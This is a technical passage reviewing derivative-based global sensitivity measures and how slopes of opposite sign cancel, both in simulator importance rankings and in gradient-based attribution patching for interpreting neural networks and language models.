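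The function is linear in each input when the others are fixed, so without noise the global scores (with all directions kept) equal $\nu$. In practice, noise affects them less because their steps are longer. In theory it makes them infinite, since two random points can be arbitrarily close, but Yue and Ökten use a numerical integration rule with five points on each side of the starting value. By a rough calculation, noise adds about $2{,}000k^2$ under that rule.

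| Noise $k$ | Added to each ν | Added to each global score | Ranking by ν | Ranking by global score, all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | about 0.2 | mostly right | right |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | about 20 | fails | right except for inputs 1 and 6 |
| 1 | 2,000,000 | about 2,000 | fails | deteriorates |

Adding the same amount to every score would not change their order if the estimates were exact. But at $k=0.1$ the standard error of each $\nu$ is about 200, even with 20,000 sample points, and the true values differ by at most 99.

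Noise also distorts the activity scores. All ten forward differences at a point share the same base run, so the noise in that run adds $k^2/h^2$ to every off-diagonal entry. At $k=0.01$ this creates a false direction with equal weights on all ten inputs and an eigenvalue of about 1,100, compared with about 390 for the function's own leading direction.

Even without noise, keeping only one direction ($m=1$) misordered the three least important inputs. The slope for input 1 is $1+10z_2$. The interaction part, $10z_2$, averages to zero and lies mostly outside the leading direction, so with $m=1$ the score reflects little more than the average slope, and the cancellation problem returns. When Yue and Ökten kept one direction at low noise, their global scores for these inputs followed the closed indices, which for a single input are the first-order indices and leave out interactions.

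The test puts $\nu$ at a disadvantage because it uses such a small step. For a function that is linear in each input, any step gives the exact slope, and with $h=0.1$ the low noise would have added 0.02 to $\nu$ instead of 200. Yue and Ökten also report that Morris's $\mu^*$ was at least as robust as their own measure and ranked the inputs consistently with the Sobol' indices. With a step of ⅔, noise adds only $4.5k^2$ to the mean squared elementary effect. For an analyst with a noisy simulator, $\mu^*$, which dates from 2007, may therefore be enough.

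### The power network and the counterexample

A second test uses a standard model of an electrical network with 14 nodes. The output is the voltage at node 9, and the inputs are the power at each node, normally distributed with standard deviations equal to half their means. Node 4 has the second-largest total index, 0.22, and nodes 6 and 14 have 0.09 and 0.082. But after normalisation, nodes 4, 6, 13 and 14 each have a $\nu$ of at most 0.00003. The global scores, by contrast, rank the top six nodes as 3, 9, 4, 13, 14, 6, which is close to the total-index order of 3, 4, 9, 13, 6, 14.

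It is hard to tell how much of this failure is due to $\nu$, because Yue and Ökten describe normalisation only as dividing each score by the sum of the scores. They do not mention multiplying $\nu$ by the variance of the input, which is necessary for a fair ranking. The standard deviation is 47 at node 3 and 1.75 at node 11. If the output were linear with equal slopes, these two nodes would have the same raw $\nu$, but node 3 would contribute over 700 times as much variance.

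Missing scaling may not fully explain this, though. The global scores have the same units as $\nu$ and were normalised in the same way, yet they agree well with the total indices. Perhaps the inputs were on a common scale from the start. In that case, the bound for normal inputs requires node 4's variance times $\nu$, divided by $D$, to be at least 0.22. If this quantity is at most 0.00003 of the sum over all nodes, the sum must exceed 7,000, compared with 19 for the three-input example. Ordinary curvature would not produce such a large sum, but a few extreme slopes might, or numerical errors in the iterative solver that computes the voltage.

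The counterexample of Sobol' and Kucherenko is cleaner, because all four inputs have the same range and the scores have exact values. For inputs 1 to 4, the global scores are 1.22, 1.58, 1 and 1, while the values of $\nu$ are 1.22, 3.26, 1 and 1. The global scores remove most of the exaggeration for input 2 but still rank it above input 1, when the two should tie.

### Cross terms and the return of cancellation

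The derivative-based Shapley value, which Duan and Ökten introduced in 2023, also uses the entries off the diagonal. A Shapley value comes from game theory. It divides a total among players by averaging what each one adds on joining the others, over every order in which they could join. Here the players are inputs, and the worth of a group is the sum of its diagonal entries in $C$ plus one copy of each cross term between its members. Each cross term then splits equally between two inputs, and Kucherenko gives the result as

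$$\phi_i = \nu_i + \frac12\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

Computing it takes little more work than computing $\nu$. For a model that predicts Boston house prices from eight inputs, it took 6.81 seconds, while KernelSHAP, a widely used method for attributing predictions to inputs, took 3.7 hours.

The cross terms in this formula keep their signs. For $x_1-3x_2$, the slopes are 1 and −3, so their product is −3:

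$$\phi_1 = 1-\tfrac32 = -0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = 9-\tfrac32 = 7.5$$

An input that contributes 10% of the variance gets a negative score. With $x_1-2x_2$, the first input would contribute 20% and score zero. The cancellation is between different inputs, since no slope changes sign across any input's range.

The score also depends on how the modeller happens to define each input. If the modeller replaced $x_2$ with $-x_2$, say by recording a loss instead of a gain, $\phi_1$ would rise from −0.5 to 2.5 and the total indices would stay the same. When the cross terms vanish, as in the three-input example, the score equals $\nu$ and ranks $x_3$ first.

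### Entropy instead of variance

Some outputs have such long tails that variance describes them poorly. An example in Yang (2025), *Derivative Based Global Sensitivity Analysis and Its Entropic Link*, is $x_1/x_2$ with two chi-squared inputs. The inputs are equally important by their total indices, but $x_1$ is more important by measures that compare whole distributions. Entropy, $H(Y)=-\int p(y)\ln p(y)\,dy$, measures spread using the whole distribution. Its exponential, $e^H$, is an effective width, which for a uniform variable equals the length of the range.

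Yang fixes all inputs except $x_i$, takes the entropy that remains in the output and averages it over the fixed values. This average, $H_i^{\mathrm{tot}}$, has an upper bound that uses derivatives:

$$e^{H_i^{\mathrm{tot}}} \le e^{H(X_i)}\exp\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\right]\right)$$

The last factor is the geometric mean of the absolute slope, which is never larger than the ordinary mean. For independent inputs and an output that is monotonic in $x_i$, the two sides are equal. The three-input example shows what happens otherwise:

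| Input | Effective width of its effect | Upper bound | Bound ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1.47 | 2.94 | 2 |
| $x_3$ | 0.157 | 6.28 | 40 |

The true widths rank the inputs in the same order as the total Sobol' indices, but the bound puts $x_3$ first. The bound overstates each width by a factor equal to the number of rising and falling pieces in the effect, because it adds up the lengths that the pieces cover even though they cover the same outputs. Changing the measure of spread therefore does not correct the misranking caused by non-monotonic effects.

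Yang tested the ranking on 1,000 random functions of three inputs, built from shapes that included waves, valleys and steps. For about three quarters of the functions, the bound ranked the inputs in the same order as the entropy index, compared with one in six expected from guessing. But the entropy index can give a different ranking from the total Sobol' index. For the Ishigami function, a standard test with three inputs, the entropy index ranks $x_2$ first, while the total Sobol' index ranks $x_1$ first.

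Flat regions are another problem. The logarithm of a zero slope is minus infinity, so an input that has no effect in some settings gets a score of zero, however strong its effect elsewhere. The input with a slope of 100 in 1% of settings would get this score. Its entropy index is also zero, so the bound is valid, but an analyst who used the bound for screening could discard an input that accounts for most of the variance.

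### How importance changes across the model

In October 2026, *Beyond Global Importance*, by Kozlova, Helo and colleagues, proposed reporting a heterogeneity index alongside a ranking. The index measures how much the inputs' relative importance varies from one part of the model to another. To compute it, the analyst splits the simulations into regions, usually five, by the value of one input or of the output. Within each region, the analyst calculates a variance-based index for every input and rescales these into shares that add up to 1. The heterogeneity index is half the sum of the absolute differences between two regions' shares, averaged over all pairs of regions. For example, if there are two regions, and two inputs have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in one and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, the index is 0.6.

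For the three-input example, splitting the range of $x_2$ into five gives an index of 0.31. $x_2$ accounts for 61% of the variance in each outer fifth and less than 1% in the middle fifth, at the bottom of the valley. The two outer fifths have identical profiles, even though raising $x_2$ lowers the output in one and raises it in the other.

Kozlova and colleagues found the same problem in a model of the carbon footprint of wooden pallets. Using a pallet more often reduces emissions if it ends up in landfill, but increases them if it is burned, because burning the wood earns a credit for replacing fossil fuel. The disposal method therefore reverses the effect of reuse, yet splitting by disposal method gives an index of only 0.03, because variance-based indices ignore the sign of an effect. An average derivative within each region would show the reversal, so signed slopes are useful alongside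 the new index.

In benchmark tests, the index needed about 10,000 runs to stabilize, and its default regions can hide rare events. In a version of the flood model, splitting the runs by water depth gave an index of 0.19 for that output, while comparing the 0.03% of runs that flooded with all the others gave 0.64.

### Dependent inputs

The link between $\nu$ and the total index assumes independent inputs. Suppose the output is $x_1-x_2$, where both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99. Both values of $\nu$ are 1, but the output variance is only 0.02. Each derivative measures the effect of changing one input alone, whereas these inputs almost always move together, so their effects nearly cancel.

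Yue and Ökten suggest Lamboni and Kucherenko's approach, which rewrites dependent inputs as functions of independent variables and scores those variables instead. In this example, $x_2$ equals $0.99x_1$ plus an independent remainder, so the new variables are $x_1$, which accounts for 0.5% of the output variance, and the remainder of $x_2$, which accounts for 99.5%. If the analyst starts from $x_2$ instead, $x_2$ accounts for 0.5% and the remainder of $x_1$ for 99.5%. The scores are correct for the new variables, but an analyst has to justify which input comes first before applying them to the original inputs.

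One alternative is a Shapley value, and Kucherenko lists its derivative-based version as suitable for dependent inputs. An analyst can average products of slopes over a correlated distribution, but those products do not include the correlation itself. If the output is just $x_1$, then $x_2$ scores zero however strongly it is correlated with $x_1$. The zero correctly shows that the formula does not use $x_2$, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which measurements would predict the output. Yang's bound also holds for dependent inputs, although dependence makes it looser.

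### Compared with estimating the total index

With finite differences, $\nu$ and the activity scores take $n+1$ model runs per sample point, the same as the total indices alone. The global activity scores take $10n+1$. Yue and Ökten offset the higher figure by using a tenth as many sample points. The totals for the power network were:

| Measure | Model runs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol' indices | 150,000 | 245 |
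| ν | 150,000 | 254 |
| Activity scores | 150,000 | 254 |
| Global activity scores | 141,000 | 261 |

In Yue and Ökten's comparison, directly estimating the indices was faster than any of the three methods that approximate them. A replacement would be faster if it needed far fewer points to converge. Kucherenko reports that $\nu$ converged about ten times faster than the total index on a three-input test function, but Yue and Ökten do not test how few points the global scores need.

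Measures that use true derivatives can get the whole gradient from reverse-mode differentiation, which takes about as much computation as five model runs. For the power network, 10,000 points would therefore take the equivalent of about 50,000 runs, and the same gradients would give $\nu$, the full matrix, the activity scores and the entropy bound. The global activity scores cannot use this method because they need outputs at distant points. With 100 inputs, they take 1,001 runs per point, compared with 101 for the total indices.

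## Cancellation in gradient-based analysis of neural networks

The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients by reverse-mode differentiation, so derivative-based measures of a trained network take little extra work. Researchers use these measures to find which inputs a network relies on and which of its internal parts produce a particular behaviour. In both uses, slopes of opposite sign can cancel.

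### Mean, standard deviation and root mean square

*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes an R package for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of simple units feeds the next. The package differentiates the network's output with respect to each input at every row of a dataset, then reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of those derivatives. The root mean square is the square root of $\nu$. These statistics are calculated over the dataset, so the inputs may be correlated.

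Analysts can read the mean and standard deviation like Morris's $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If both are near zero, the input has almost no effect on the network's output. A non-zero mean with a small standard deviation indicates a linear effect, and a large standard deviation indicates non-linearity or an interaction.

To test the package, Pizarroso and colleagues simulated data from $Y = X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus a little noise, with standard normal inputs. They also gave the network an input $X_3$ that does not appear in the formula.

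| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | about 0 | about 2 | about 2 |
| $X_2$ | about −0.5 | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| $X_3$ | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The mean alone makes $X_1$ look as irrelevant as $X_3$, although $X_1$ accounts for eight ninths of the variance that the inputs explain. The root mean square ranks all three inputs correctly but overstates the lead of $X_1$ over $X_2$. The squared score of $X_1$ is 16 times that of $X_2$, but $X_1$ explains only 8 times as much variance. The extra factor of two is usual for a centred quadratic with a normal input.

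A second example uses real data on daily electricity demand in Madrid. Demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning, so the derivative with respect to temperature is negative in winter and positive in summer. Averaging the derivative over the year would cancel much of the effect. The package can plot the derivatives against time or against the input, which makes the reversal easy to see.

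Signs can also cancel when the package averages an input's scores across a network's outputs. In a network that classifies iris flowers into three species, the mean derivative for petal length was −0.07 for setosa, −0.10 for versicolor and 0.21 for virginica. The combined mean was 0.01, while the combined root mean square was 0.23. Class probabilities add up to 1, so an input that raises one must lower another, and the signed slopes necessarily cancel when averaged over the classes.

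These scores describe the network, and the process that generated the data may behave differently. Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three sizes on the simulated data and found that the scores hardly varied once a network was large enough to predict well. They conclude that the derivatives depend only on how well the network predicts. That is too strong in general, because functions with nearly equal outputs can have very different slopes. Take the three-input example, $f = x_1 + 8(x_2-\tfrac12)^2 + 0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$. A network that learned everything except the ripple would explain 99% of the variance, but its root mean square derivative for $x_3$ would be 0 instead of 8.9. (In this case the network's mistake would correct the ranking.)

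### α-curves

The root mean square does not show whether an input matters moderately everywhere or a great deal in a few places. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, replace it with a whole family of averages:

$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf{x}_k)\right|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

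Here $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_N$ are the points in the dataset. $M_\alpha$ is the mean absolute derivative when $\alpha=1$ and the root mean square derivative when $\alpha=2$, and it approaches the largest absolute derivative in the data as $\alpha$ grows. An α-curve plots $M_\alpha$ against $\alpha$ for one input and never decreases. A curve that stays near zero indicates an input the network hardly uses, and one that starts low and then climbs indicates an input that matters only in a small region.

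Pizarroso and colleagues' main example is $Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac1{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3}$ with 50,000 standard normal samples. The cube root is almost flat except near zero, where its slope is unbounded. At low $\alpha$, $X_3$ scores far below the other two inputs, but its curve rises steeply once $\alpha$ passes about 4 and overtakes that of $X_2$. They count this as a success because the usual summaries did not reveal the steep region.

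Whether it is a success depends on the purpose. $X_3$ contributes about 0.1% of the output variance. Moving it from −0.001 to 0.001, across the steepest part of the curve, changes the output by only 0.02. High values of $\alpha$ give even more weight to steep, narrow features than squaring does, so as a ranking by variance they make matters worse. No value of $\alpha$ corrects the order in the three-input example:

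| Input | α = 1 | α = 2 | Largest slope | Total Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.188 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 4.6 | 8 | 0.801 |
| $x_3$ | 8 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 0.011 |

A flat α-curve above zero means the slope has the same size everywhere. Pizarroso and colleagues read this as a linear effect, which is correct for the smooth functions their theorem covers. But many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. Two such units can produce $|x-\tfrac12|$ exactly. The slope of this V is −1 on one side and 1 on the other, so its α-curve is as flat as that of a line with slope 1. The signed mean differs, since it is 0 for the V and 1 for the line.

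The right-hand end of the curve is more useful for screening. If the slope for a uniform input on $[0,1]$ never exceeds $c$ in absolute value, redrawing that input changes the output by at most $c$ times the change in the input. The pair formula then limits the input's total index to at most $c^2/(12D)$, where $D$ is the output variance. However, the curve gives only the largest slope at the data points, so it can miss a steep region between them.

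On real data, the curves changed some rankings. In a network trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, blood pressure rose from fifth place at low $\alpha$ to second at high $\alpha$. In a network that predicted California house prices, latitude had a lower average slope than longitude but the largest slope at any single point. No one knows the true importance of these inputs, so Pizarroso and colleagues could only check the results against medical literature and a map of prices. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a rising curve whether an input has a non-linear effect or interacts with other inputs.

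### Attribution patching and its blind spot

The same cancellation occurs in gradient-based analysis of large language models. When a model processes a prompt, each component computes an activation, a number or list of numbers that later layers use. Interpretability researchers want to know which components cause a given behaviour, such as completing "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain".

Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment. The researcher runs the model on the Barcelona prompt but replaces the component's activation, $a$, with its value, $a'$, from a contrasting prompt about Beijing. The effect is the resulting change in some metric $M$, such as the log-probability of "Spain". Each component needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a prompt of 1,024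 tokens.

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\underbrace{M(a')-M(a)}_{\text{true effect}} \;\approx\; \underbrace{(a'-a)\cdot\nabla M(a)}_{\text{estimate}}$$

Two forward runs and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. This section compares the estimate with the true effect of the swap rather than with the total Sobol' index, so components are misranked when the order of their estimates differs from the order of their true effects.

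For example, let $M(a) = a^2$, and suppose we change $a=0$ to $a'=1$. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is 0, but the true effect is 1. Judging $x_2$ by its slope at the midpoint, where the curve has its minimum, is the same mistake. In the opposite direction, from 1 to 0, the estimate is −2 and the true effect is −1.

With some metrics, every component starts at a minimum, where its gradient is zero. One example is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero before patching and never negative, so all the gradients at that point are zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that attribution patching cannot work with this metric. They instead use task-specific metrics, such as the difference between the model's scores for a right and a wrong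 answer.

A flat region can hide an effect in the same way. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. When one of them is close to 1, the weights barely respond to small changes, but a full swap can still change them substantially. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly after each swap and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the components involved takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

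### Signs that cancel across prompts

Researchers usually want to measure a component's importance over many prompts. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1 on half of them and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Its signed scores then average to zero, for the same reason that the derivative with respect to $x_2$ averages to zero.

The remedy is the one that turned $\mu$ into $\mu^*$. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair of prompts and average afterwards. To see how much would otherwise cancel, they compute

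$$1-\frac{\left|\sum \text{effects}\right|}{\sum\left|\text{effects}\right|}$$

for each component, summing over the prompt pairs. Effects of 3 and −1 give 0.5, and complete cancellation gives 1. They found that effects often cancelled over 120 prompt pairs that test indirect object identification. In this task, the model has to work out that if Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives someone a drink, that person is Jessica. They did not measure how much the absolute values improved the results. Their formal definition of a component's true importance also takes the absolute value only after averaging, so it can still assign zero to a component that matters on every prompt.

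Edge attribution patching applies the method to connections between components, which researchers call edges. Syed and colleagues define an edge's score as the absolute value of the estimate, calculate it for each pair of prompts, and then take the mean. Estimates of opposite sign therefore do not cancel between pairs. Averaging the estimates before taking the absolute value would let them cancel. In either case, contributions can cancel within a single pair, because the estimate is a sum of signed terms, one for each number in an activation.

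Taking absolute values does not make the individual estimates accurate. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The fitted line had a slope of 0.53, so an estimate was typically about twice the true effect. For the edge they examined most closely, the metric flattened along the swap, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

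The scores still did well at the coarser task of separating important edges from the rest. Researchers had already worked out by hand which edges perform each of three behaviours. Edge attribution patching recovered those edges better than ACDC, an established method based on activation patching, for two of the three behaviours, and it used far less computation. This kind of screening can tolerate errors that would spoil a ranking. Syed and colleagues got even better results by using the gradient scores to shorten the list of edges and then running ACDC on those that remained.

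### Signs that cancel inside one backward pass

In a language model, a component's output affects the final prediction both directly and through later layers. The backward pass adds the contributions from all these paths, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel within the gradient for a single prompt. Taking absolute values prompt by prompt does not undo this cancellation.

Suppose the direct effect of a swap is 10 and the indirect effect, through one later layer, is −9, so the true total is 1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10-9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value.

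Researchers normally run exact activation patching only on the components with the highest estimated scores. This exposes scores that are too high, but leaves components whose scores are wrongly near zero unchecked.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed GradDrop to find such components. It blocks the gradient through each of the model's $L$ layers in turn and recomputes all the estimates each time. For each component, it then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by $L-1$, because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero. In the example above with 11 layers, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other nine gives 0.1. The score is $(10+0.9)/10 = 1.09$. This is so close to the true effect only by coincidence, but the component now ranks high enough for someone to check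 it.

They tested this on Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. GradDrop greatly improved the scores of the three neurons that attribution patching had underestimated most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which indicates heavy cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect to cancel, but effects along two indirect routes may have cancelled each other.

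GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half that number if the software reuses intermediate results. It helps less over many prompts, because the routes rarely cancel on all of them, so Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. Even without GradDrop, attribution patching did better than every other approximation they tried, so these failures affect a minority of components. They also describe a check for remaining failures, which patches random groups of low-scoring components together and uses the results to bound the largest effect the method could have missed.

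### Correcting for curvature

GradDrop does not help with $M(a)=a^2$ at $a=0$, where there is only one route and the gradient along it is zero. Taking absolute values does not help either. If $M(a)=0.1a+a^2$ and $a$ starts at 0, swapping in 1 for one prompt pair and −1 for another gives estimates of 0.1 and −0.1, but the true effects are 1.1 and 0.9. The linear term changes sign with the direction of the swap, while the quadratic term, which the estimates omit, adds 1 in both cases. The average absolute estimate is therefore 0.1, a tenth of the true average.

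In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, added the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta = \delta\cdot\nabla M(a) + \tfrac12\,\delta^T H\,\delta$$

Here $\delta = a'-a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. The correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes one more backward pass for each component. For $a^2$, the corrected estimate is $0+\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot1 = 1$, which is the true effect.

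A single correction can still fail. For $M(a)=a^4$, both the slope and the curvature are zero at $a=0$, so the estimate for a swap to 1 is 0. Zhang and Wang therefore split the swap into several equal steps, recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each, and add up the results. Two steps give 0.63 for $a^4$ and five give 0.93, compared with a true effect of 1.

The tests covered 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows seven of these combinations. Each figure is the mean error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual tasks, the model recalls a fact.

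| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | |
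| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations, by between 4% and 92%. In the other, Pythia-410M on indirect objects, it more than doubled the error because the swap is so large that the curvature at its start poorly represents the rest of the path. Five steps brought the error below its original level.

Integrated gradients, the main baseline, averages the gradient at several points along the swap (ten in this comparison) and multiplies by the change. With enough points it gives the exact effect, for the same reason that an elementary effect is the average slope over its step. At equal computation, five-step correction tied with it on seven of nine tasks and beat it on two. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for the largest models, at about 25 GPU-days per task, but by their count five-step correction needs the same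 ten backward passes per component, so only one-step correction scales better.

Two other baselines did worse. Integrated Hessians, which uses second derivatives to measure interactions, had a larger error than five-step correction on all nine tasks. GIM, which changes how gradients pass through attention and normalisation, was significantly worse than no correction on 12 of 13 tasks, although it was designed for a different goal.

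On the factual tasks, errors are still 32% to 64% even with five steps. Integrated gradients stopped improving at almost the same error levels on the smaller models. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get finer, so the remaining errors may mean that the metric changes abruptly between the points they sample.

The correction can also improve rankings. One attention head in GPT-2 was the 7th most important component by true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. One correction step moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang had flagged this head in advance with a reliability score, which divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. On GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The score is a rough filter. With a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates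 that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that inaccurate.

### Measuring a few effects exactly

In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, took a different approach, which does not need second derivatives. They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. The method works as follows:

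1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every component.
2. Run exact activation patching on a small sample of components, drawn evenly from those with large and small estimates.
3. Find the median error in that sample and add it to the estimate of every component that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

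The baseline skips the sample and uses the same running time for exact measurements of the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, the new method's mean error was lower than the baseline's by 17% on indirect objects, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. In a smaller comparison on Gemma, the new method also had a lower error than the second-order correction and integrated gradients at the tested settings.

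The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction made results worse in eight of nine settings. Some of the gain on Gemma came from rounding, and the gain shrank to between 10% and 23% when they rescored the results at higher numerical precision.

A method can have lower error without producing a better ranking. Both the new method and the baseline found nearly all of the ten most important components on Gemma. Adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate also preserves their signed order, though it can change their order by absolute size.

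Errors also recur from one prompt to the next, so Zhang and colleagues learned a separate correction for each component from a set of calibration prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79% for two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. That comparison is with uncorrected estimates, not with a baseline that had the same budget. They project that the calibration will save more computation than it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts. The correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on indirect objects with Qwen2.5-7B.

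These average effects are signed, so a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has a true average of zero. Even a perfect correction would give zero. To measure how much such a component matters, a researcher would still have to take the absolute value of each prompt's effect before averaging.

### Recursive feature machines

Some learning algorithms use derivative-based scores while they are being trained. A recursive feature machine, a method that Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced, is a form of kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the output at a new point from the training points, giving more weight to those nearby. The recursive version learns which directions should count towards the distance:

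1. Fit a kernel regression with the ordinary distance, which treats all directions alike.
2. Compute the gradient of the fitted function at every training point, and average the products of slopes to get the gradient outer product matrix, $C$.
3. Refit with the squared distance between two points $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{z}$ redefined as $(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{z})^T C\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{z})$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.

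For the earlier example $(x_1+x_2)^2$, where every entry of $C$ is 8, the new squared distance depends only on how much $x_1+x_2$ differs between two points, so the algorithm treats points with the same sum as identical.

A proof from May 2026 shows that the matrix recovers the relevant directions in kernel regression. This is closer to screening than to ranking, because it separates the directions that affect the output from those that do not. Recovering them does not imply that the matrix gives the largest weights to the directions that contribute the most variance.

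The three-input example suggests why it might not. With the true slopes, the new distance would stretch $x_1$ by a factor of 1, $x_2$ by 4.6 and $x_3$ by 8.9, so $x_3$, whose ripple accounts for 1% of the variance, would get the most weight. This may be reasonable for prediction, because the algorithm needs finer resolution in directions where the output changes quickly. But the weights would mislead anyone who read them as a measure of importance.

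In practice, the algorithm uses the slopes of its own fitted function. With 1,000 random training points, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.055 away, more than one wavelength of the ripple. The first fit would probably smooth the ripple out and give $x_3$ a low weight. With more data, the algorithm could begin to resolve the ripple, which would raise the weight of $x_3$ and make the weights a worse guide to importance.

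No one appears to have tested whether this bias towards steep, low-variance effects matters for recursive feature machines. One could test this directly by training them on functions with known total Sobol' indices, varying the numbers of waves and training points, and comparing the diagonal of $C$ with the indices.
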